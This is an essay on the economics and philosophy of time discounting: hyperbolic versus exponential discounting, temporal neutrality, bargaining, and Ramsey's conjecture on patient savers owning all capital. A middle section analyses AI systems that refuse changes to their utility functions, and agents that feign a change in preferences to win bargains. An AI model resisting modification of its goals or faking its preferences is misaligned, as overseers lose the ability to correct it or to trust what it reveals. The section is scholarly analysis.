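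Callender thinks that even the case against hyperbolic discounters has a gap in it. In a typical experiment, people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but also prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. They express both preferences on the same day, so they haven't reversed anything yet. Callender uses three conditions from the economist Yoram Halevy to show what is missing:

- *Stationarity*: seen from a single date, moving two rewards later by the same amount doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
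- *Consistency*: the agent's preference between two dated rewards stays the same as time passes.
- *Invariance*: if the rewards and the date of choice all move later together, the preference stays the same.

Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. Stationarity, together with some standard axioms, makes discounting exponential. Experiments typically find that people violate stationarity, but people can be exploited only if they violate consistency. People who violate one must violate the other only if they satisfy invariance. In a field experiment in rural Nigeria that Callender describes, 43% of subjects violated consistency, but only about half of those also violated stationarity. Those who violated consistency but not stationarity tended to be short of cash after unexpected losses of income, and changing one's mind after such a loss may be sensible.

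Callender then builds the best argument he can for exponential discounting, but he doesn't accept it. In this argument, the threat of exploitation supports consistency, the arbitrariness of caring about calendar dates supports invariance, and consistency and invariance together imply stationarity. Callender objects that a trader who wants to exploit a hyperbolic discounter must know when its preferences will change and at what prices, and few people ever meet such a trader. A hyperbolic curve can also match an exponential one for a whole lifetime and differ only afterwards. And people change for good reasons. Callender says we would find it more strange than rational if someone explained that they had bought a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago.

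Ahmed takes exploitability more seriously as a sign of irrationality, but he describes an agent whose discounting is not exponential and who still can't be exploited. At first, the agent values a good a third less if it is moved from one day away to two, but only a tenth less if it is moved from eight days away to nine. A week later, when those eighth and ninth days are one and two days away, the agent still values the good only a tenth less on the later day. It has grown more patient at just the rate needed to prevent a preference reversal. Ahmed finds this hard to justify, since he sees no reason why an agent's age should affect how much it cares about next week. But if the agent discounts because of an unknown hazard rate, each day it survives is evidence that the hazard is low, so it should become more patient. This changes its effective discount rate, while its pure rate can stay at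 zero throughout.

These arguments limit the shape of discounting but not the rate at which an exponential discounter discounts. As Callender says, such an agent may "care only about the moment". He does describe a case in which a steep exponential discounter seems to reverse its preferences. It spends a fortune over a wild weekend and on Monday wishes it hadn't. The regret arises because people care much less about pleasures once they are over, and this affects patient savers too. After fifty years, a patient agent that gives no weight to past consumption will wish it had spent nothing and had 1,218 coins instead of 739. If this kind of regret proved irrationality, nobody could rationally spend anything.

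### Temporal neutrality

A critic who condemns a steep but constant discount rate has to object to the preference itself. Temporal neutrality is the view that a benefit's date is not in itself a reason to care about it more or less. The philosopher John Rawls held that "the mere difference of location in time" gives no rational ground for such a preference, and Henry Sidgwick had argued much the same in the nineteenth century. *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting* (Smartt, 2021) presents neutrality as a case of a broader principle that arbitrary features of a good shouldn't influence anyone's preferences about it. A temporally neutral agent can still discount for risk or for changes in what it will be able to enjoy, as long as its pure rate, the discount for time alone, is zero.

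If neutrality is correct, a steep discounter is irrational even if it starts so rich that nobody ever overtakes it. The patient agent is irrational too, though less so. Suppose both agents know they will live for exactly a century. A neutral agent in their position would start by consuming 1 coin a year and increase this by 5% a year, for a total undiscounted utility of 250. The patient agent's preferred plan gives 246 and the impatient agent's gives 162. By the neutral standard, discounting at 1% is as bad as losing 4% of one's consumption throughout life, and discounting at 5% is as bad as losing 59%.

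Greene, in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, defends neutrality and objects to how Callender uses it. Writers like Rawls wanted a rate of zero. Greene says that citing them in favour of any constant rate is like citing someone who thinks all taxation is theft in favour of a flat tax. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* sets out what a rate of zero would require. If an agent's preferences depend neither on the calendar date nor on which moment is the present, its discounting must be exponential, but the rate can be anything. A rate of zero follows from a stricter condition, that the delay between two goods doesn't matter either. An agent that prefers a red car to a blue one must then prefer the red car even if the blue one arrives today and the red one in a hundred years.

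The same paper argues that anyone who wants this stricter condition must give up a view that most economists share with David Hume, that preferences can be criticised only when they conflict with one another. Greene agrees that the dispute depends on this view, and is willing to give it up. He thinks an agent that favours the near future prefers, for an arbitrary reason, a life that is worse by its own standards. This criticism seems fair against a person who admits that their life as a whole would go better if they saved more, and who still doesn't save. It applies less clearly to an agent like the impatient saver, which has never accepted the undiscounted total as its standard.

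Callender responds to neutrality by arguing that nobody in the real world has a pure time preference. Time brings ageing, risk and changing tastes, and a world without them would be too remote from ours to tell us how to discount. He compares time with space. People dislike living far from a trailhead or close to a dump, but nobody looks for a pure preference about distance behind these dislikes. Greene answers that a bad reason is still bad when it is combined with others. If someone prefers a fish and chip shop partly because it is cheap and partly because it is more likely to give them food poisoning, the second reason is still irrational. Smartt adds that there may be a fact about what a preference rests on even if we can't tell what it is. If Greene and Smartt are right, Callender's point makes it hard to find out who violates neutrality, but doesn't show that violating it is rational.

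Other critics accept that pure time preferences exist and think they are harmless. Callender mentions someone choosing between opera tickets for this month and next who has no other reason to prefer either date and goes this month. It would be harsh to call this irrational. But that person loses nothing by going early, whereas the impatient saver loses a great deal of later consumption, so the example does little to show that the saver is rational.

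The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a reason for discounting that isn't arbitrary. On his view, people have special reason to care about their own future partly because memories, beliefs and character traits link them to their future selves. These links weaken over time, so it can be rational to care less about the distant future. Ahmed replies that different links plausibly fade at different speeds. If half of an agent's memories and a fifth of its character traits disappeared each day, and both mattered equally, a benefit two days away would be worth 68% as much as one a day away, but a benefit three days away would be worth 72% as much as one two days away. Because this discounting isn't exponential, a trader could exploit the agent in the same way as the hyperbolic discounter with its melons. Parfit's reasoning could support a steep constant rate only if all the links faded equally fast.

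Neutrality also has a problem when agents live for ever, as the two savers do. A neutral agent that earns 5% and plans one splurge can always make it bigger by waiting another year. It never has a reason to stop waiting, so it ends up like the saver that never spends. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", and it is Greene's one reservation about neutrality. To avoid it, Greene might allow a very slight preference for the near future, but only for an agent that lives for ever.

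## Would an impatient agent choose to become patient?

If the impatient agent can edit its own preferences, it could lower its pure discount rate from 5% to 1% a year, follow the patient agent's plan from then on, and end up just as rich. Whether it would want to do this depends on which rate it uses to judge the change.

### Judging a new rate by the old one

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all goal-pursuing AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains why with an AI that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. Until it switches, the AI judges both goals by how many paperclips would result, so it will probably keep wanting paperclips. The paper concludes that a rational agent should change its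 utility function only if it expects to do better by its current one.

A discount rate is part of a utility function, so the same test applies. The impatient agent scores the change at 5%, and at that rate, living by the patient agent's plan is as bad as losing 55% of its consumption for ever. So it refuses, unless someone pays it enough. With logarithmic utility, moving from a rate ρ to a new rate ρ′ is as bad as a permanent cut x, where

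−ln(1 − x) = ln(ρ/ρ′) − 1 + ρ′/ρ

For a move from 5% to 1%, the right-hand side is 0.81. To make up for that, the agent's wealth would have to grow by a factor of e^0.81, or about 2.25. The payment would have to be about 125 coins, more than the 100 coins the agent owns.

The agent would accept much less to change in small steps. It would move from 5% to 4% for 2.3 coins. It would then judge the next offer at 4%, and four such steps would take it to 1% for a total of 39 coins. If someone instead offered 400 steps of a hundredth of a percentage point each, an agent that judged each step on its own would accept a total of about 0.4 coins.

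Miller and colleagues describe a similar trap. An AI that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and to build trust, each changes its goals to value both equally. Then a powerful third AI, which wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they now value the extra thumbtacks more than the lost paperclips. The first AI accepted both changes willingly, yet it ends up opposed to what it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have included in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goals. An impatient agent could protect itself the same way, or it could look ahead and refuse the first change.

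### What a hyperbolic discounter would change

A hyperbolic discounter does have a reason to modify itself, because it expects to abandon some of its present plans. For example, the one that lost melons to a trader gives a melon t years away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Suppose that today, and again in ten years, it can choose between 60 melons at once and 100 melons a year later. It can leave its preferences alone, stop discounting altogether, or fix today's weights to calendar years, so that year 10 still has a weight of 1/11 and year 11 a weight of 1/12 when year 10 arrives.

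| | Choice today | Choice in year 10 | Score by today's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its preferences alone | 60 at once | 60 at once | 65.5 |
| Fixes today's weights | 60 at once | Waits for 100 | 68.3 |
| Stops discounting | Waits for 100 | Waits for 100 | 58.3 |

The agent does best by locking in the weights it now gives to rewards at different times. It wants its future self to wait, but it doesn't want to wait today, so it would rather stay as it is than become fully patient.

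Fixing the weights eventually makes the agent look patient. After a century, it gives each year only about 1% less weight than the year before, and this rate keeps falling. An observer who met it then might conclude that it had converged on a low discount rate, even though it had spent the century consuming according to its original, impatient weights. A steep exponential discounter wouldn't change even this much, because its present and future preferences already agree.

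### Patience as bargaining power

An agent may also want to change its utility function because of how others will treat it. Omohundro allowed for this exception, and Miller and colleagues quote his example of an agent that gives itself a taste for costly revenge so that others are afraid to attack it. They list three conditions that cover most such cases: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others will act towards it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

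Bargaining can meet all three. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a cake until one accepts the other's proposal. Each rejection delays agreement by one round, which multiplies the value of the cake by δ1 for the first agent and δ2 for the second.

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, derives the result. Let x be the share that agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that agent 2 keeps when it proposes. A responder accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as waiting a round and proposing, so the proposer offers exactly that much:

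1 − x = δ2 × y

1 − y = δ1 × x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

Ray proves that no other outcome is possible if neither agent believes threats that the other would not carry out. If they did believe such threats, any split could be an equilibrium.

Suppose the first proposer has a discount factor of 0.9 and its opponent has one of 0.99. The proposer gets 0.01/0.109, or about 9%, of the cake. If its own factor were also 0.99, it would get 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%. In both cases the opponent accepts the first offer, so the proposer gets its share immediately. Even an agent that cares very little about next year would prefer 50% of the cake today to 9%. It should become more patient if, judged by its current discount factor, this gain is larger than what it loses by acting more patiently in everything else it does.

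The patient agent keeps its advantage even when delays are short. As rounds get shorter, the proposer's share approaches ρ2/(ρ1 + ρ2), which depends only on the ratio of the two pure rates. At 5% and 1% a year, the impatient agent would get a sixth of the cake even if each round lasted a minute.

But this assumes the agents can't borrow against the cake or invest it. If the two savers were dividing coins, and both could borrow and lend at 5%, both would discount the coins at that rate and split them about evenly.

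Where patience does help, an agent does better by being more patient than its opponent than by matching it. A proposer with a discount factor of 0.999 would get 91% against an opponent with 0.99. The opponent has the same incentive, and if both moved to 0.999, they would return to an even split, each more patient than it originally wanted to be. Miller and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to be strong among AIs that compete for survival. They argue that such AIs could converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing each other.

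This can make agents converge, but not necessarily on patience. In another of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates any deal giving it less than $80 will probably get $80, however impatient it is, though two such agents would get nothing. An agent that can rewrite its preferences in public may therefore do better by becoming a stubborn bargainer than by lowering its discount rate.

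### Showing, feigning or hiring patience

The opponent bases its offers on how patient it thinks the agent is. If the agent secretly raises its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, the opponent will still expect it to accept about 8% when responding. The agent can reject such offers until the opponent learns better, but that takes time. In *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti study a model in which one player may have either of two discount factors. In one version, where that player can delay its first demand, agreement takes substantially longer. An impatient agent considering this change would prefer a quicker way to prove its new patience. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only their utility functions.

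Since the opponent responds to apparent patience, an agent does even better if it can fake the change, because it gets the larger share and keeps its original preferences. Miller and colleagues make this point about changes to utility functions in general, and add that other agents will know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. Faking patience should therefore work best when preferences are hard to inspect, which is also when a real change would be hard to prove.

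A temporary change might avoid the problem, but only if the agent set a timer beforehand, because once it was patient it would judge the change back by its new rate and refuse. The timer would also have to be long or well hidden from the opponent. Suppose the opponent can see that the agent will return to a discount factor of 0.9 after ten rounds. Working backwards from that date shows that the agent can get only about 13% of the cake in the first round, because an opponent with a factor of 0.99 loses little by waiting.

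Hiring a patient negotiator is often simpler than becoming patient. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) credits Thomas Schelling with first explaining how a bargainer can gain from having less freedom of choice. Handing the decision to someone else is one way to give up that freedom. Suppose the agent hires a negotiator with a discount factor of 0.99, who keeps a tenth of whatever she wins. She wins half of the cake, so the agent gets 45% of it instead of 9%, and its own discount rate stays the same. Even if she took 15 rounds to reach a deal, the agent would be slightly better off than if it had settled for 9% at once.

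The opponent must believe that the agent can't overrule the negotiator, or it will wait for the agent to lose patience. The negotiator may also have aims of her own. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* examines how a seller who hires an intermediary to deal with a buyer can write a contract that both gives the intermediary the right incentives and strengthens the seller's position against the buyer. A patient negotiator may also hold out for longer than the agent would like.

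### How much patience helps in experiments

Patience helps people when they bargain in the laboratory, but only a little. For *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) recruited 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, for three versions of a bargaining game. Each student played ten rounds against changing partners, with $50 to divide each time. The bargaining took place in one session, but every rejected offer delayed the eventual payment. In the main version, the delay was a week for one player and a month for the other, assigned at random and known to both. After every rejection, the game also had a 25% chance of ending with nothing for either player.

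Players with weekly delays opened by demanding 54.1% of the money on average, and players with monthly delays demanded 52.1%. Over the last five games, the averages were further apart, at 54.7% and 51.5%. The difference is statistically significant, but about half of all opening offers were equal splits.

The design makes a large gap unlikely because both players face the same risk of termination, which gives them a strong reason to settle. If players value money 1% less for each week of delay, a steep rate, Rubinstein's formula predicts opening demands of about 60% and 55%. So the gap in the experiment was perhaps half the gap that selfish players would have produced.

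In a second version, both players had to wait an extra week for any payment, even after an immediate agreement. The advantage of weekly delays then mostly disappeared, and both groups opened at 53.2% on average. In a third version, rejections cost both players a week, but one of them also had the extra week's wait at the start. A constant discount rate predicts no difference, yet the players with the extra wait demanded more, at 53.3% against 51.9%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to present bias, a preference for immediate rewards. A player who can't be paid today has less reason to settle quickly. This suggests that arranging for any payment to arrive late is another alternative to becoming patient.

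Patience seems to matter less when other bargainers can't see it. Kim and colleagues also measured some students' own time preferences, and these hardly predicted how they bargained. In *Time Preferences*, Manzini (2001) measured her subjects' discounting and then had them bargain over payments that would arrive either the next day or a month later. The proposers learned their opponents' discount factors, but their opening offers were largely unrelated to them. Her result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because her subjects had the information they needed and seem not to have used it. Kim and colleagues' delays may have been easier to understand than a measured discount factor.

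Other experiments impose the discounting by shrinking the money over time. In Leng (2023), *A Rubinstein bargaining experiment in continuous time*, players could make offers at any moment, and a lower discount rate on its own raised a player's share of the payoff. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* also gave players unequal discount factors. It found that fairness and learning, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome, and that people tended to refuse inequitable offers.

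An agent that bargains with people would therefore gain much less from becoming patient than the jump from 9% to 50% suggests. It might gain a lot more against opponents that don't care about fairness.

### Long-term goals and long-term planning

Writers on AI disagree about whether a capable AI would have a low discount rate. Some of their arguments are about what the AI wants, and others are about how well it plans.

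Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, favours temporal neutrality in final goals and compares a pure discount rate to racial discrimination. He points out that at 5% a year, it would be worth saving one person from torture today even if 168 people were tortured a century later as a result. He also reports Carl Shulman's argument, which extends the same weights into the past. If each earlier year counts for 5% more, helping one person in 1600 is worth more than helping a billion people today. An AI with such a rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to devote all its resources to finding a way to travel back in time.

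Shulman's argument works only if the AI's weights keep growing as dates go further into the past. An AI that discounts future benefits at 5% and gives no weight to the past has no reason to seek time travel. Even if the weights extend backwards, the argument gives people a reason not to build such an AI or share its preferences, but it gives the AI no reason to change, since searching for time travel is a sensible use of resources by the AI's own weights.

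A different argument, from online discussions of AI safety, is that agents tend to converge on long-term thinking. Its supporters point out that even a short-sighted agent has to understand that a rock will still be there next year, so it already reasons about periods much longer than the one it cares about. They argue that nobody knows how to separate thinking about the long term from caring about it, and that most programs that can think about it will also care about it. They accept that a skilled planner with a steep discount rate is possible, but think it would be very unnatural.

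The usual reply is that an agent can know that the rock will last and still not care. An AI could always prefer one paperclip now to a hundred a minute later, and still be very good at getting paperclips quickly. This reply relies on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A related reply is that an AI that cares about results now will not modify itself to be more patient, because it would then get fewer results now.

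This last reply is right about an AI that already has a steep, constant discount rate and faces no one it needs to impress. But the claim that such AIs will be rare is a prediction about which goals AIs will have, so the reply doesn't refute it. The rock example supports that prediction less than it may seem to, because it shows only that a short-sighted agent needs long-term *knowledge*.

Formal work on what capable agents have in common doesn't settle the question either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove that under broad conditions an agent will gather resources even from places it doesn't care about. But their agent values only the final state of the world, so it doesn't discount the future. Suppose an agent that can't trade wants to maximize its discounted total of energy, and a solar panel takes one unit of energy to build now and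 returns two units in twenty years. At a discount rate of 1%, the return is worth 1.64 units today, so the agent builds the panel. At 5%, the return is worth 0.74 units, so an agent that can plan twenty years ahead equally well doesn't build it.

Some people expect a rational agent's discount rate to match some fact about the world, such as the interest rate or the rate at which paperclips decay. That is plausible for the effective rate, but it doesn't settle what the pure rate would be. Others suspect that an AI with a short-sighted goal will eventually lose out to one that makes better use of the universe. That would be selection, which could happen without any impatient agent choosing to become patient.

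## Does the most patient agent end up owning everything?

At a fixed return of 5%, the patient agent's wealth doubles about every 17 years. That can't continue once the agent owns a large part of an economy's capital, because extra machines and buildings add less and less to output, so the return falls as savings pile up.

### Ramsey's conjecture

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked where this process would end if families lived forever and discounted the future at different constant rates. By the Keynes–Ramsey rule, a family's consumption grows while the return on capital, net of depreciation, is above its pure discount rate, and shrinks while the return is below it. If the return were 3%, a family with a rate of 1% would still be building up wealth, and one with a rate of 5% would be living off its capital. As the patient family saves, the return falls further and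 the other family keeps running down its wealth. The patient family has a reason to save more until the return reaches 1%.

Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant an income so high that more would not make a family happier. A family that has reached bliss stops saving even if the return is still above its discount rate, so in Ramsey's version every family with a rate below the return ends up rich. Even the 5% family could end up rich if the economy could supply bliss to everyone while capital still earned more than 5%. Later economists mostly dropped bliss, and without it the return falls until it equals the lowest discount rate, so only the most patient family ends up owning capital.

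To apply this to the two savers, suppose they own all the capital in an economy, and workers, who save nothing, earn the rest of the output. Suppose also that capital earns 10 coins a year in total, however much of it there is. The savers' initial 200 coins then earn 5%, and 1,000 coins would earn 1%. With logarithmic utility, each saver still spends a share of its wealth equal to its pure rate.

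| Year | Return on capital | Patient agent's wealth | Impatient agent's wealth | Patient agent's wealth if the return stayed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 349 | 47 | 739 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 585 | 11 | 5,460 |
| 200 | 1.2% | 845 | 0.3 | about 298,000 |

The ratio between the two agents' wealth still doesn't depend on the return. But the patient agent's wealth now levels off at 1,000 coins, and the impatient agent loses nearly everything, whereas it kept its 100 coins for ever when the return was fixed at 5%.

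Judged at the impatient agent's own 5% discount rate, the falling return is as bad as a permanent cut in consumption of about 21%. But the other agent's saving causes this loss, and the impatient agent couldn't have prevented it by being patient, because the return would have fallen faster if both had saved at the patient agent's rate.

As capital grows from 200 coins to 1,000, output rises by about 16 coins a year. Capital still earns 10 coins a year, so all of the increase goes to the workers as wages.

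Hayashi (2020) notes that in this kind of model only the most patient household survives economically, regardless of how much each household earns or how much capital it starts with. The size of the difference in discount rates doesn't change this outcome, but it greatly affects how long it takes. If two agents start with equal wealth, one with a discount rate of 1% needs about 115 years to hold 99% of the capital when its rival's rate is 5%, and about 4,600 years when its rival's rate is 1.1%. Ramsey warned that an economy might take centuries to reach equilibrium, or might approach it without ever reaching it.

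### What everyone else lives on

The impatient saver in the table ends up with almost nothing to spend because its only income is from capital. In 1980, the economist Robert Becker turned Ramsey's conjecture into a formal model in which every household earns a wage and none can borrow, so no household's wealth can fall below zero. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, the return equals that household's pure rate, and every other household spends its entire wage.

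Suppose the return has already fallen to 1%, and the impatient agent has 100 coins and a wage of 5 coins a year. It at first spends almost 15 coins a year and cuts this by about 4% every year. After about 27 years, its capital is gone and its spending has fallen to 5 coins a year, where it stays.

Households without capital can still consume most of what an economy produces. If two-thirds of net output goes to wages and a hundred households share the wages equally, the 99 without capital consume 66% of net output. The remaining household owns all the wealth but consumes about a third of the output.

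If households can borrow freely, the impatient ones end up with much less. In 1982, Truman Bewley studied an economy with complete markets, in which a household can sell any of its future income to pay for consumption now. He proved that the consumption of every household except the most patient tends to zero. At a return of 1%, a permanent wage of 5 coins a year is worth 500 coins today, so the impatient agent can start by spending 25 coins a year even if it owns nothing. Its spending then falls by 4% a year and drops below its wage after about 40 years. After a century, it spends less than half a coin a year, and the rest of its wage goes to its creditors.

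The impatient agent would still choose to borrow, even though borrowing makes it far poorer in the long run. At its own discount rate of 5%, the agent values this plan as much as never borrowing and earning a wage about 2.25 times as high.

Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015), in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, connect the two results by letting households borrow against their next N periods of wages. In the steady state, all but the most patient borrow as much as they can, and each of them consumes

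wage × β^N

where β is the *most patient* household's discount factor. If that household discounts at 1% a year and the others can borrow against fifty years of wages, each of the others ends up owing about 39 years' worth. Interest at 1% takes 39% of its wage, and it consumes the other 61%. With a limit of ten years it would consume 91%, and with a hundred years 37%. As N grows without limit, its consumption approaches Bewley's zero. Total output is the same in each case, so easier credit only moves consumption from the impatient households to the patient one.

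For human families, Becker's ban on borrowing is probably more realistic than Bewley's complete markets. Few lenders would accept a promise that a borrower's great-grandchildren will hand over their wages. An agent that lives for centuries and can sign binding contracts over its own future income would be closer to Bewley's case.

### Does the economy always get there?

Becker's steady state is a position the economy could stay in, but its existence doesn't guarantee that the economy ever reaches it. In 1987, Becker and the mathematician Ciprian Foias proved a weaker result that holds along every path the economy can take. At some point after any date, however late, each household other than the most patient will have no capital, though it may own some between those times.

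They found that if a larger capital stock always earns more in total, the economy settles down, and from some date on the most patient household owns everything. Without an assumption of this kind, the capital stock can cycle forever.

Becker and colleagues construct a similar cycle with two households, the more patient of which has a discount factor of 0.5. Capital wears out completely each period, and the stock alternates between 0.94 and 1.125 units. The smaller stock earns a return of 700% and the larger one loses half its value, so the larger stock earns far less in total despite being a fifth bigger. The more patient household does own all the capital throughout this example, and the compound average return over the cycle still equals its pure discount rate of 100%, so the cycle contradicts only the prediction that the economy settles down.

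*On Ramsey Equilibrium* (Becker, Dubey and Mitra, 2014) gives a stronger counterexample, an economy in which the most patient household holds no capital in infinitely many periods. In those periods less patient households own all the capital, so the most patient one never takes over for good. This can happen because saving depends on more than patience. A household that expects a much higher income next period has reason to hold nothing now, however patient it is, and when wages and returns swing widely, the best times to save can differ between households. The economy is also inefficient, since a different path of investment could provide more total consumption.

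The same paper proves that the patient household does end up owning all the capital if a weaker version of the 1987 condition holds. The weaker condition is that a household that owned all the capital and earned its share of the wages would always have a higher income when there was more capital. The cycle with returns of 700% and −50% violates this condition too, because such a household would have an income of 5.3 units with the larger capital stock and 8.5 units with the smaller one.

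Ramsey's conjecture has stronger support in continuous time, which is how he stated it. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, keep the ban on borrowing and prove that the economy converges to a single steady state from any starting point. They also prove that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, and that the ban causes no inefficiency. A plausible reason for the difference from discrete time is that a capital stock that changes smoothly can't jump from too low to too high in one step, as it does in the cycle. In unpublished work from 2011, Kirill Borissov proved convergence in discrete time too, by assuming that firms pay wages before production instead of after it.

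The counterexamples therefore give little reason to doubt that patient savers accumulate capital when returns change gradually. But they show that a lower discount rate doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent ends up with everything, even without risk.

### Economies with several owners

Just before he stated his conjecture, Ramsey described an economy in which people start their working lives with nothing, care nothing for their heirs and spend all they have before they die. People with discount rates below the return on capital save when young and spend later, while those with higher rates borrow when young and repay when old. The most patient can't take over, because nobody accumulates for longer than one lifetime and new savers keep replacing those who die. People with quite different discount rates can therefore own capital at the same time. So his prediction of two classes depends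 on families passing on both their wealth and their patience.

New arrivals can allow less patient agents to own capital even if nobody dies. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy that people keep joining with no wealth. They find that it has a single long-run equilibrium if utility has constant relative risk aversion and capital and labour can substitute for each other well enough. In some cases only the most patient own capital, and in others less patient agents do too. The existing owners must keep saving just to maintain the amount of capital per person, and they do so only if the return stays above their discount rate. If the return also stays above the discount rate of somewhat less patient people, those people save as well.

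The standard results also assume that each household ignores its own effect on the return on capital. That is reasonable for one household among millions, but not for one that owns all the capital in an economy. When such an owner adds capital, it earns less on everything it already has, so it stops saving sooner. Suppose that output rises as a fixed power of capital and that capital always earns a third of output. Ignoring depreciation and wages, an owner with a pure rate of 1% would stop when the return was still 3%. At that return, a rival with a rate of 2% would want to save, but one with a rate of 5% wouldn't. In 2002, the economist Gerhard Sorger gave examples in which households with this kind of market power all own capital in the long run.

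#### Impatience that rises with wealth

Stokey and Lucas (1984), in *Optimal growth with many consumers*, dropped the assumption that each agent's discount rate is fixed. In their model, agents become less patient as they become better off. The economy then has a unique steady state in which every agent has something, and it moves towards that state from any starting point.

For example, suppose the patient agent's discount rate is 1% plus half a percentage point for every coin it consumes in a year, and the impatient agent's is 5% plus half a point per coin. If the return on capital settles at 6%, the patient agent consumes 10 coins a year and the impatient one 2, and both discount at 6%. If their only income is the return on their capital, the patient agent owns about 167 coins and the impatient agent about 33. The patient agent is richer, but it doesn't end up owning everything because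 its discount rate rises as it consumes more.

Getting richer seems at least as likely to make people more patient as less, since a poor household may have urgent needs that make it hard to wait. If wealth does make agents more patient, the wealth gap grows even faster. The example also implies that both agents would have the same discount rate in the steady state, but Epper and colleagues found that more patient Danes were richer. Their result doesn't support the model, though it doesn't rule it out for an economy still approaching a steady state.

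An agent could also keep wealth because it enjoys having it, whatever its discount rate. Suppose the impatient agent earns a wage of 5 coins a year and a 1% return on its wealth, and a 1% increase in its wealth pleases it a tenth as much as a 1% increase in its consumption. It would then keep about 13 coins permanently instead of spending all its wealth.

#### Progressive taxation

A progressive income tax can have a similar effect, because an agent decides whether to save by looking at what it keeps after tax. In 1997 the economist Pierre-Daniel Sarte showed that, if marginal tax rates rise with income, households with different discount rates can all own capital in the long run. In such a steady state, each owner's income settles where

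r × (1 − marginal tax rate) = ρ

If the pre-tax return is 6%, the patient agent stops saving when its marginal tax rate reaches 83%, which leaves it with an after-tax return of 1%. The impatient agent stops at a marginal rate of 17%, which leaves it with 5%. Whatever the pre-tax return, the impatient agent must keep five times as much of an extra unit of income as the patient agent for saving to be worthwhile.

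Taxes can therefore keep several agents owning capital more easily when their discount rates are close together. With discount rates of 1% and 2% and a return of 2.5%, the patient agent would face a marginal tax rate of 60% and the impatient agent 20%. A flat tax would not keep both as owners. If everyone paid 50%, the patient agent would stop saving when the pre-tax return fell to 2%, or 1% after tax, and the impatient agent would still have no reason to hold capital. In the long run, the flat tax would also reduce the capital stock and therefore wages.

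#### Present bias

In the usual model of present bias, an agent multiplies the weight of all later periods by a number b below 1, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2018) finds that when agents discount this way, one of them still ends up with everything, though it need not be the one with the lowest pure discount rate.

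They assume logarithmic utility, complete markets, a standard production function and agents that foresee their own later bias. Each agent consumes a fixed share of its total wealth, including the value of its future wages. With a pure rate of ρ per period, the share is

ρ / (ρ + b)

The agent that consumes the smallest share of its wealth takes over. An unbiased agent has b = 1, so a biased agent saves as much as an unbiased one with a rate of ρ/b. If the patient agent has a pure rate of 1% and b = 0.5, it behaves as if its rate were 2%. It would still beat the impatient agent, but it would lose to an unbiased agent with a rate of 1.5%. If its b were below 0.2, it would behave as if its rate were above 5% and lose to the impatient agent too.

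Which agent wins can also depend on technology. Drugeon and Wigniolle show this in a second economy, where the return is fixed and utility is not logarithmic. Take an unbiased agent with a pure rate of 5% and a biased one with a pure rate of 3% and b = 0.7, and let θ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value, be 0.5 for both. At a return of 2%, the unbiased agent loses 5.6% of its wealth a year and the biased agent loses 7.1%. At a return of 5%, the unbiased agent's wealth is constant and the biased agent's grows by 2.4% a year. The biased agent has the higher growth rate once the return exceeds about 3.25%. So an invention that raises the return on capital can change which agent comes to dominate, without any change in their preferences.

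### The discount rate of a group

Patient members can also come to dominate a group's decisions about the distant future without owning more than anyone else. Suppose the patient and the impatient agent must choose one policy for both and agree to average their discount factors. The table shows the average weight on a benefit at three dates, and the constant yearly discount rate that would produce the same weight.

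| Years ahead | Patient agent's weight | Impatient agent's weight | Average weight | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.0067 | almost 0 | 0.0034 | 1.1% |

Over long periods, the impatient agent's weight becomes so small that the average comes almost entirely from the patient agent. Averaging the two *rates* instead would give 3% at every date, and a benefit 500 years away would then count about 1/11,000 as much as it does in the table.

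*Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) studies a group whose members have different discount rates and share resources efficiently. The impatient members consume more early on and the patient members consume more later. The group's discount rate at each date is an average of its members' rates, with the most weight on those who can most easily accept a change in their consumption at that date. With logarithmic utility, each member's weight is their share of consumption. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that the group's rate falls over time if people become less averse to a gamble of a given size as they grow richer, an assumption most economists think is realistic.

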